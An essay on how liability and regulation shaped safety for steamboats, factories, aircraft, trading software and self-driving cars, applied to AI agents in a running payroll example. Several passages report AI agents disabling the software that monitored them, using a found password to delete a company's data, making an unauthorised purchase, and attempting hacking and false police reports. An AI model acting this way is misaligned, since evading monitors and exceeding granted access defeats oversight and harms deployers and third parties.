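American steamboat engineers in the 1830s were in much the same position as the payroll employee. When a boiler exploded, people tended to blame the engineer, who might have trained for only three months. But the boat's design played a part. The engine's main shaft drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. If the crew kept the fire going at the dock, the water could fall so low that the heat weakened the exposed metal. Most explosions happened at or near a dock.

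Congress first tried to prevent these explosions mainly through liability, then added technical rules fourteen years later. State legislatures went further with factory accidents and, from about 1910, largely took them out of negligence law.

### A presumption of negligence

The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848 (cited in Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994). Alabama required inspections from 1826, and several other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws "virtually ineffective" because each applied only to travel within one state.

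After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study the causes. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water turned into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. But Congress didn't legislate until 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 people.

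That July, the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which made it much easier to sue. A burst boiler was now "full prima facie evidence" of negligence, so the injured person won unless the owner proved that neither he nor his crew had been careless. A captain, engineer or pilot whose inattention killed someone on board could go to prison for up to ten years. The act also required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months.

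The presumption worked when a case reached court. In *Steamboat New World v. King*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied it against owners who could not show that they had been careful. But injured people brought few suits, according to Langlois and colleagues, partly because many steamboat owners could not have paid the damages. The inspections also achieved little. Inspectors depended on a $5 fee from the owner. The Act required only their opinion that a boiler was sound, and looking at a boiler reveals very little about how much pressure it can hold.

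In 1843 the U.S. Congress still didn't know what a good boiler inspection involved. It was asking experts whether to test boilers with water pressure "or what other plan is best" and what pressure limit the law should set. The Franklin Institute had published useful results, but few people on the rivers knew of them. So there was no agreed test that a careful owner could use or that a victim could accuse an owner of skipping. Liability after an explosion gave owners a reason to prevent one, but there were no technical standards to show them how.

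### Pressure tests, licences and a locked valve

The U.S. Congress's amending Act of August 1852 supplied standards for most steamers that carried passengers.

| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler test | The inspector's opinion | Filling the boiler with water under pressure, at one and a half times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler of standard size, and less for a weaker one |
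| Inspector's pay | A fee from the owner | A government salary |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire "experienced and skilful" ones | Inspectors examined and licensed them, and could revoke the licence |
| Safety valve | The crew had to open it when the boat stopped | Inspectors could also put one valve beyond the crew's control |

The valve is the most interesting change for human oversight. Crews could raise the steam pressure by weighing down the safety valves. The Act made this a crime, but a valve that nobody on board could touch would release the steam even if the crew broke the law.

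The Act also required a boat to stop if the river pilot on watch thought fog made it unsafe to continue, or if the engineer on watch thought damaged machinery did. The captain could overrule them, but then he and the owners had to pay for any resulting injury to passengers, and "no degree of care or diligence" would excuse them. Under a similar rule, the payroll company would be strictly liable if its employee had asked to pause the agent and her manager had refused.

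Congress added these rules to negligence law without replacing it. A judge in *Swarthout v. New Jersey Steamboat Co* held that an inspector's certificate was not conclusive, and that injured people kept their ordinary right to sue. Langlois and colleagues write that the 1852 Act removed the presumption of negligence. But the Act repeals only earlier laws that conflict with it, and federal judges still presumed negligence from an explosion in *Posey v. Scoville and others* (1881) and *Rose v. Stephens & Condit Transp. Co* (1882). The court in *Rose* based the presumption on the nature of an explosion. If the presumption continued throughout, it can't explain why boats became safer after 1852.

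### How much credit the 1852 Act deserves

Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Adding up their yearly figures gives these totals:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 28 |

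In this table, the death rate fell by more than 60% after the 1838 Act and by about 70% after the 1852 Act. But travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, as mechanics made many small improvements to engines and boilers. After allowing for this trend, Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the 1838 Act and a large one from the 1852 Act. Their projections imply that about 130 explosions would have occurred between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier pattern had continued, compared with the actual 47.

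That is good but not conclusive evidence that the second Act worked. It rests on 36 years of data, and other things changed at about the same time. Boat owners had begun to fit pumps that kept working at the dock, and glass water gauges became practical around 1850. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report that summarised the Franklin Institute's research. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the regulations did. They looked for signs that the improvement had started in 1848 or 1850 instead, and found none.

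They disagree with the historian John Burke, who in 1966 presented the Acts as rescuing a failing unregulated system. Enforcement was also uneven at first. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that inspectors had been "too free and easy" with owners. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes a dispute over a patented safety device that the Treasury introduced. Still, inspectors now had a yearly pressure test that an owner could fail, and the 1838 Act had provided no such test.

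### Three defences against injured workers

Factory owners were easier to find than steamboat owners and more often able to pay. But an injured worker still had to prove that the employer was careless, and even then could lose to any of three defences, which Witt calls the "unholy trinity" in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*.

The doctrine of assumption of risk held that a worker who took or kept a job accepted its ordinary dangers and any others he knew about or should have noticed. *Work-Accidents and the Law* (Eastman, 1910) describes a seventeen-year-old laundry worker who told her foreman about a loose board in front of her machine. Nobody repaired it, and it later flew up and threw her hands between the rollers. She lost her claim because she should have known the board was dangerous, though she might have won if the foreman had promised to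 fix it.

Under contributory negligence, a worker whose own carelessness helped cause the accident recovered nothing. Eastman, a lawyer, thought this unfair in trades that demanded speed and daring, and asked how long a careful structural ironworker would keep his job.

The third defence was the fellow-servant rule, under which an employer was not liable for a worker's injury if another employee's carelessness caused it. American courts adopted it in the 1840s, partly on the theory that workers could watch each other and that wages already reflected the danger. Eastman illustrates it with a railway worker who puts a car of dynamite in the wrong part of a train. The train crashes many miles away, and the explosion kills a station agent and a farmer's cow. The farmer can recover the cow's value from the railway, but the agent's widow gets nothing, because her husband and the careless worker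 had the same employer.

Pennsylvania's courts also measured the employer's care by what was usual in the trade, an approach that the court in *The T.J. Hooper* rejected two decades later. One man lost his case after a bucket dropped its load of iron on him. Newer buckets had stronger handles, but he couldn't show that the old kind had gone out of use.

### What Eastman counted

Eastman and her colleagues investigated all 526 deaths at work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, from July 1906 to June 1907. They also traced injured men through three months of hospital records. Their investigation gave a much fuller picture than court decisions could, since most families never went to trial.

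She could trace what employers paid the families of 235 married men who were killed. Of those families, 59 received nothing and another 65 received $100 or less, which was enough for a funeral. Only eight were known to have received more than $2,000. Injured men did little better. Of the six who were totally disabled for life, three received nothing, and the most any of them received was $365.

One of the dead, whom Eastman calls Adam Rogalas, earned $1.60 a day at a grain company. The floor above him collapsed under stored grain, and a building inspector testified that its supports were obviously inadequate. His widow, who had four children and was expecting a fifth, refused the company's offer of $400 and sued for $20,000. She took in washing and begged at the door of her church for about a year before the trial, where the judge ordered the jury to find for the company.

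Cases in busy courts often took two or three years, and up to five with an appeal. The witnesses usually worked for the defendant and feared losing their jobs. Many families therefore settled early for whatever the company's agent offered.

The defences were only part of the problem. By Eastman's estimate, employers or their managers were solely to blame for 30% of 377 fatal accidents, and the dead men or their fellow workers for 28%. Both sides shared the blame for 16%, and neither was to blame for 26%. Even if courts had abolished all three defences, there would have been nobody to sue over the accidents in that last group.

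Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, make a similar point with seven studies from several states. On average, about 43% of bereaved families received nothing. But other surveys found employers at fault in fewer than half of accidents, so even more families might have received nothing if negligence law had been strictly applied. The average payment, including families who got nothing, was a little over half a year's wages. Accidents happened regularly in dangerous industries, and victims bore most of the cost because compensation depended on proof of fault.

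### Compensation without fault

New York passed the first modern workers' compensation law in the United States in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down the next year. Moses (2019) traces the idea to Germany, which had introduced accident insurance in the 1880s. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states passed such laws, according to Fishback and Kantor (2000) in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*.

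The new laws covered nearly all work injuries, whoever was at fault. In return, workers generally gave up the right to sue and accepted limited payments. In New Jersey, the widow and children of a man who had earned the average wage of $14.83 a week received $6.67 a week for nearly six years, worth about two and a half years of his income. By 1915, only 2.9% of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut received nothing.

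Self-interest, as well as sympathy for victims, helps explain why the laws passed so quickly. *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States, 1900-1930* (Fishback and Kantor, 1998) attributes them to a coalition of workers, employers and insurers, all of whom expected to gain. State legislatures and courts had begun to weaken employers' legal defences, which led to more lawsuits and less predictable awards, so many employers preferred a fixed insurance premium. They also recovered some of the cost by paying lower wages, mainly to non-union workers. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* adds that union leaders had long opposed workers' compensation because successful lawsuits sometimes brought very large awards.

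Reformers also expected fewer accidents. Eastman had argued that employers would never have a compelling motive to prevent accidents until every death and injury carried a "uniform and unescapable penalty", though she thought production would still come first. Fishback and Kantor report that after the switch, fatal accident rates fell in manufacturing but rose in coal mining. They suspect prevention cost mine owners more. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* describes American miners working in separate underground rooms, where they were hard to supervise. Mine owners had to rely on each man to prop up his own roof, while factory owners could put guards on machines. Better benefits may also have made some workers a little less careful.

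Even in manufacturing, compensation wasn't the only cause. U.S. Steel set up a company-wide safety committee in 1908, before any of the compensation laws, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations*. However, *Improving Workplace Safety in the Ontario Manufacturing Industry, 1914–1939* (Silvestre, 2011) finds that factory inspection had failed to reduce accidents and that the compensation law gave employers their reason to invest in safety. On steamboats, inspection seems to have worked where liability had not. Inspection may have worked better there because one pressure test covered the main danger, while a factory could injure someone in hundreds of different ways.

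### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, compared steam power with ordinary software in her essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. The historians and economists discussed above were not writing about AI, so the comparisons below with AI agents are inferences from their evidence, not claims by AI scholars.

The current situation with AI agents most closely resembles that of steamboats between 1838 and 1852. NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on how to measure the risks of AI systems reliably, much as Congress in 1843 did not know how to test a boiler. If courts presumed negligence whenever an agent caused harm, that would help claimants, but developers would learn little from it about which tests to run before release. The small firms that deploy agents may also be unable to pay for a large loss, as many steamboat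 owners were.

A limit that the agent cannot change is a fairly direct equivalent of the locked valve. OpenAI's agents were able to disable the software that monitored them, and PocketOS's agent found a password that let it delete the company's data. In both cases the safeguard depended partly on the agent not using the access available to it.

The fellow-servant rule resembles the defence that an AI agent acted by itself, because in both the company blames someone or something that cannot pay damages. California has barred the defence that an AI acted by itself, but a customer can still face something like assumption of risk if she agreed to terms of service that exclude liability for lost data. She may also depend on the defendant for evidence, since the company usually holds the agent's logs, just as Pittsburgh employers employed most of the witnesses.

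### Where it breaks down

Inspectors could test a boiler because its main danger depended on one quantity, the pressure at which it would burst. No single quantity measures the danger of an AI agent. Whether it deletes the wrong file depends on its instructions, its tools and what it encounters during the task, so it may pass every test and still fail on its first unusual job. The basic design of western steamboat engines had also settled by the end of the 1830s, so a rule written in 1852 stayed relevant for years. A rule written for AI agents could go out of date much sooner, because developers replace their models every few months.

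Steamboats spread more slowly than AI agents. Travel on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, which gave engineers and legislators 27 years to learn from explosions that each destroyed one or two boats. An AI developer can send a faulty update to all its customers in a day. It can also send a repair just as quickly, whereas steamboat owners had to refit their boats one by one. Railway, for example, added a delay to deletions within days of the PocketOS accident.

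Workers' compensation would be harder to copy for AI agents than the boiler rules. It covered a defined group of people, each with a known employer who could buy insurance in advance, and a worker's wage gave a simple measure of what the family had lost. Agents can harm customers, strangers and other companies, with losses ranging from burns to missing payroll records, and a company has no wage on which to base a payment. The main exception is an employee injured at work by her employer's agent, but existing compensation laws would usually cover her already.

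The contrast between factories and coal mines may be more useful than the compensation scheme. Making a company pay for accidents improves safety most when the company can prevent them cheaply. A deployer that controls its agent's permissions is in the factory owner's position. A deployer that can neither restrict its agent nor follow what it does is closer to the mine owner, and making it pay for every accident might compensate victims without making the agent much safer.

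## Aircraft, trading software and cars: when a human supervisor was the safeguard

A locked safety valve protected steamboat passengers even if the crew paid no attention. Boeing, the trading firm Knight Capital, Uber and Tesla all relied to some extent on a person to catch a machine's mistake. Their machines did much narrower jobs than an AI agent, but investigators, regulators and courts examined the failures closely, and their findings show what each company assumed about the person and where those assumptions were wrong.

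### The pilots Boeing had in mind

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they pushed the plane's nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a horizontal surface at the tail. A high reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

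Boeing knew that MCAS might activate by mistake, and rated this hazard "major", the second-lowest of four levels. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American agency that investigates transport accidents, Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem, correct it immediately and follow a procedure they had memorised. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but didn't simulate a broken sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time.

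Three crews faced that combination. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, countered MCAS several times before the captain cut the power to the stabilizer. He switched it back on, the problem returned, and he cut it again and flew on by hand. After landing he told an engineer about some of the warnings. The plane had the same fault on its next flight, with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few. All 189 people on board died.

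The American aviation regulator, the FAA, then ordered airlines to add a fuller description of the fault and the procedure to the flight manual. Four months later the same kind of failure struck an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The flight data suggest that the crew cut the power, as the procedure instructed, but by then the plane was pulling hard towards the ground. They apparently restored the power about half a minute before the crash, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

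Boeing said the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly, Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board*. But the aviation magazine Flying notes that Boeing had given them no specific training on MCAS. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider every warning that might accompany a failure and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

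Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance and it used them for all its models, which would have been evidence of care in a negligence case. But in a 2002 joint study, the FAA and the industry had warned that nobody had a method for estimating how likely human error was with a given design. The missing simulation also seems inexpensive compared with the possible loss. The payroll company would make a similar mistake if it tested its employee with one obvious error on a quiet morning, then relied on her to catch a subtle one among forty requests.

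Most of the legal consequences fell on Boeing. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors later accused it of breaking that agreement, but a judge dismissed the case at their request in November 2025. A jury acquitted a former Boeing pilot, the only individual charged. In the civil litigation over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted liability and agreed not to blame the pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed a law telling the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times.

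### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the part that counted completed trades, so the program would not stop on its own.

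On August 1 Knight began using the new code, and orders reaching the eighth server started the old program. While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's software sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American securities regulator, describes how much of Knight's protection depended on people. Knight didn't require anyone to check the technician's work. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading opened at 9:30, senior employees saw huge positions building up on their main risk monitor. The monitor showed no limits and raised no alarm, and its figures lagged when trading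 was heavy. The employees had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system, so they tried to repair it while it traded. One repair removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those too.

An automatic limit would have helped far more than faster employees. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, to a total of about $6.65 billion, so a working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

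The SEC applied its 2010 market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading. This is close to a negligence standard for automated action, since the rule doesn't require that nothing go wrong. The SEC examined how the firm had arranged its controls rather than how alert any individual had been. It said a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Even at $1,000, that check would have been worth doing if it reduced the chance of such a loss by more than 1 in 460,000.

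Knight had also reviewed its controls, but it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and the SEC held that this did not certify that the controls were adequate. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

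Knight paid $12 million to settle, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court ruled on them, so the order isn't binding precedent for a negligence claim. The SEC didn't have to prove that anyone besides Knight had suffered a loss. But a claimant's lawyer could use the order to show what a regulator considered reasonable for fast software in 2013. In 2014 the SEC added stricter technology rules for stock exchanges and other central market systems, but they didn't cover most brokers.

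### Uber's safety driver

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Uber expected the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. Htin notes that Vasquez was streaming the television show *The Voice*. She looked up about a second before the impact.

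The NTSB found in November 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the automatic braking that came with the car. These choices left the driver as the main protection against a mistake by the software.

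The NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one. It could check recordings of its drivers' behaviour but rarely did.

Htin treats the case as an example of attention fading during passive monitoring. This explains only part of what happened, because Vasquez had been looking at her phone throughout the trip, against Uber's rules. It is reasonable to hold her partly responsible, but Uber had more reason than she did to expect this kind of failure, since it employed many such drivers and could have monitored them.

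Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury divided the fault. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had wanted developers to submit safety plans for federal review before testing. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator, instead ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

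### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using it on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

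McGee told the police that he had been looking down, and later accepted that watching the road was his job. Tesla argued that he was the only cause of the crash. Beth Bloom, a federal trial judge in Florida, let the main claims go to a jury anyway, because an injury can have more than one cause (*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025). She also rejected Tesla's argument that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger, because a jury could find that the danger of relying on Autopilot was less obvious than the danger of driving without looking.

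The evidence about McGee's earlier driving was awkward for Tesla. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, each of which turned Autopilot off. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that he could turn it back on by shifting into park and then back into drive. Tesla had recorded his misuse without significantly restricting him. The owner's manual also said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and similar roads, but the software let him use it in Key Largo. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers better, but Tesla didn't reply.

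In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The full award was $329 million, according to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so the company owed about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled separately, as Fortune (2025) reported.

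Tesla repeated in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that McGee was the sole cause. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

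*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the best case for Tesla. The claimants said the car should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber answers that none of this was customary in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that a car which brakes for more hazards will also brake for hazards that aren't there. It fears that companies will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to blame for not adding others.

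The argument is fair for automatic braking, but much weaker for restricting the roads on which Autopilot could be used. Autopilot already lowered its maximum speed off the highway, so it could evidently detect the type of road. A longer suspension after each strikeout would probably have needed only a software change, and one of the claimants' experts thought it would have prevented the crash. Causation is more doubtful, because the claimants' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, as drivers of ordinary cars do.

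The jury decided claims of defective design and inadequate warnings under product liability law, not negligence. But one of Florida's tests for a defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to the Hand formula. The marketing evidence may also have affected the result. Tesla had claimed in an advertisement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A company that sells an agent as able to work unsupervised, but requires constant supervision in its terms of service, could expect a lawyer to show the jury both the marketing and the terms.

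By the time of the trial, NHTSA had also investigated Autopilot. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* counted 467 crashes and 14 deaths in the investigation. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls on driver attention, but still didn't confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

### What a deployer should now expect

A human supervisor can be disengaged, uninformed or too slow, and can take the blame for someone else's design. The table applies each of these problems to the payroll company whose agent deleted a customer's records.

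| Failure | Clearest case | At the payroll company | Could the company have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too slow | Knight's staff watched the losses grow | The deletion finishes before the employee can react | Yes, as soon as it knew how fast the agent works |
| Disengaged | Uber's driver and McGee | The employee approves her fortieth request unread | Yes, and her approval times would show it |
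| Uninformed | The 737 MAX crews | She doesn't know that the agent can confuse two genuine records | Yes, if the developer gave a warning or ordinary testing would have revealed it |
| Blamed for the design | Uber's driver | The company points to a policy that makes her responsible for every deletion | Yes, since the company wrote the policy |

Even a small payroll company that has never read an aviation report could expect failures of this kind. Laboratory research on attention and automation bias is decades old, and some developers now publish figures on how often people approve their agents' requests. A deployer that claimed in late 2026 that it hadn't expected a reviewer to stop reading would have a hard time convincing a jury.

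The deployer has its best defence when the supervisor was uninformed about the agent's weaknesses, because the deployer may have known no more than she did. Airlines, for example, depended on Boeing for information about MCAS. If the deployer was equally uninformed, more of the blame should go to the developer. The defence fails if the deployer received a warning and didn't pass it on.

Blaming the supervisor can lead to another accident, because a company that thinks the employee's carelessness explains everything has little reason to change the agent's permissions. The two Tesla outcomes described by Marquette University Law School and the Florida verdict also show that blaming the supervisor is an unreliable defense. It worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver was a claimant and had been drinking. It failed to clear Tesla when the victims were bystanders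 who had done nothing wrong, and many people harmed by agents will be in the same position.

### Why supervision has worked better in aviation

These four cases are all failures, so they can't show how often human supervision succeeds. Commercial aviation has relied on both people and automation for decades, and it has become very safe. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that the risk of death worldwide was about one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977. In 2018–2022 it was one per 13.7 million, about 39 times lower, even though those years include both 737 MAX crashes.

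Automation is only part of the reason flying became safer, because engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training improved too. Some of the benefit also came from machines that supervise people. Ground-proximity systems warn pilots about to fly into a hillside, and the computers on many newer jets stop pilots from putting the plane into a dangerous position. The overall accident rate therefore can't show how many crashes pilots prevented by catching a computer's mistake.

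Still, pilots work under very different conditions from the payroll employee. Two licensed people check each other, and they have more than one set of instruments. The law limits their working hours. They regularly practise emergencies in a simulator, and they can usually disconnect the automation and fly by hand. When a plane crashes, public investigators find out why, and other airlines learn from it. The NTSB adds that a system should be designed to limit the consequences of any human error, a principle experts generally accept.

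The Lion Air crew that landed safely had several of these conditions in their favor: time to notice a pattern, a switch that worked and enough training to fly without the automatic system. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit also helped. Their landing shows that a crew could survive the fault, roughly as Boeing had assumed. But a safety plan has to work for ordinary crews on bad days, and two of the three crews that faced the fault didn't recover.

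Even trained pilots do badly when one of the conditions is missing. Htin describes the loss of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021. The system that controls engine power malfunctioned, and the pilots didn't check the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disconnected, they couldn't recover. Htin blames their trust in a normally reliable system and their lack of practice with uneven engine power.

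A payroll company can't reproduce an airline's whole system, and shouldn't have to when only records are at risk. It can copy the cheaper parts. Besides planting errors, it could rehearse stopping the agent and periodically restore a backup to check that it works.

### Where an AI agent is different

Rehearsing for failures is harder with agents because their tasks are open-ended. MCAS could only move the stabilizer, and Boeing still failed to test the combination of warnings that mattered. An agent with access to email, files and payments can fail in far more ways than anyone can simulate. A court therefore shouldn't expect a deployer to have trained its staff for the exact failure that occurred, but it can expect the deployer to have reduced the number of possible failures by removing access the agent didn't need.

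In another respect, agents are easier to supervise. A plane can't stop in mid-air while its crew works out a problem, and a driver at 62 mph has very little time to react, but a payroll agent can usually wait over a weekend for its supervisor. If the supervisor had only two seconds to stop a permanent deletion, somebody had decided not to make the agent wait, so a deployer that says its employee had no time to react may be describing its own carelessness.

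The companies and people in these cases also had strong reasons to avoid an accident. Pilots and drivers risk their own lives, and Knight lost its own money, but their precautions failed. A payroll company has less reason to be careful because its customers bear most of the loss.

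## Harm that remains after reasonable care, and the proposed remedies

Even a careful payroll company would sometimes lose its customers' records. In the earlier worked example, if the company kept a backup and reviewed deletions, the agent would still cause an expected loss of $590 a day, or one $500,000 loss about every two years and four months. Reasonable care requires nothing more, so the company isn't negligent when a loss occurs, and the customer bears it.

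Residual harm is the harm people should still expect after taking every precaution that reasonable care requires. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties. The furniture maker chose its payroll company and could have asked for better terms, but a third party, such as a stranger whose website an agent breaks into, has no chance to negotiate beforehand.

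Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes how OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs in February 2025. The reporter had logged it in to his grocery account but hadn't authorised a purchase, and OpenAI had built a safeguard to stop the agent from spending money without permission. Haykel concludes that agents may cause harm even when their design isn't grossly negligent. OpenAI may still have been negligent in the ordinary sense, since a spending limit outside the agent's control might have worked better.

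One remedy for residual harm is a no-fault scheme, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame, much as workers' compensation does. If developers and deployers funded the scheme according to the harm their agents caused, they would also have a reason to prevent that harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that such a scheme should cover only injuries caused by AI, because someone who loses a hand to a badly programmed robot needs the money no more than someone who loses one to an ordinary saw. He thinks a legislature might reasonably create a broader scheme if AI brings mass unemployment, but as part of a larger economic reform.

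### How much the agent runs

The economist Steven Shavell distinguishes how carefully people carry out an activity from how much of it they do, which he calls the activity level. Courts applying negligence law usually examine only how careful people were.

Suppose the payroll company takes every reasonable precaution, but each clean-up of a customer's files still causes the customer $10 of expected harm. The first clean-up each month is worth $40 to the company, the second $15, the third $6 and the fourth $2. (These figures are invented.)

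| Clean-ups per month | Total benefit to the company | Expected harm to the customer | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $10 | $30 |
| 2 | $55 | $20 | $35 |
| 3 | $61 | $30 | $31 |
| 4 | $63 | $40 | $23 |

Two clean-ups are best overall. But a company that pays only when it is careless will run four, because each one benefits it and it does each one carefully. The last two clean-ups earn it $8 and cost the customer $20. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would stop at two.

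This matters more for agents than for most activities because a firm can start a hundred more of them in minutes, whereas it would have to recruit and pay a hundred more clerks. A hundred agents like the one in the first example would cause one $500,000 loss about every eight days, even though the firm took reasonable care with each of them.

Carrying on an activity at all can sometimes be negligent, and Ramakrishnan cites two cases in which judges said so. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman hit by a ball from a cricket ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there at all. Ramakrishnan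 also found no case in which an AI developer had defended a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions, presumably because a jury would dislike the other argument.

These cases make it plausible that a court would find a developer negligent for releasing a model that was too dangerous to release. They help much less with the third and fourth clean-ups in the table, or with the hundredth agent. In those situations no single decision looks unreasonable, and a judge would have to tell a business how much of a lawful activity it may do.

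### A lawsuit against the activity itself

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an order freezing development of the most advanced models, and they seek no damages.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the attack on Hugging Face, then lists other incidents, including an agent that tried to hack a university's digital library and one that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits allege that the defendant companies can't reliably control their systems and don't fully understand them. "Defendants must be stopped," they write. This is an argument about activity level,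 because if no precaution works well enough, the only way left to reduce the harm is to reduce the activity that causes it.

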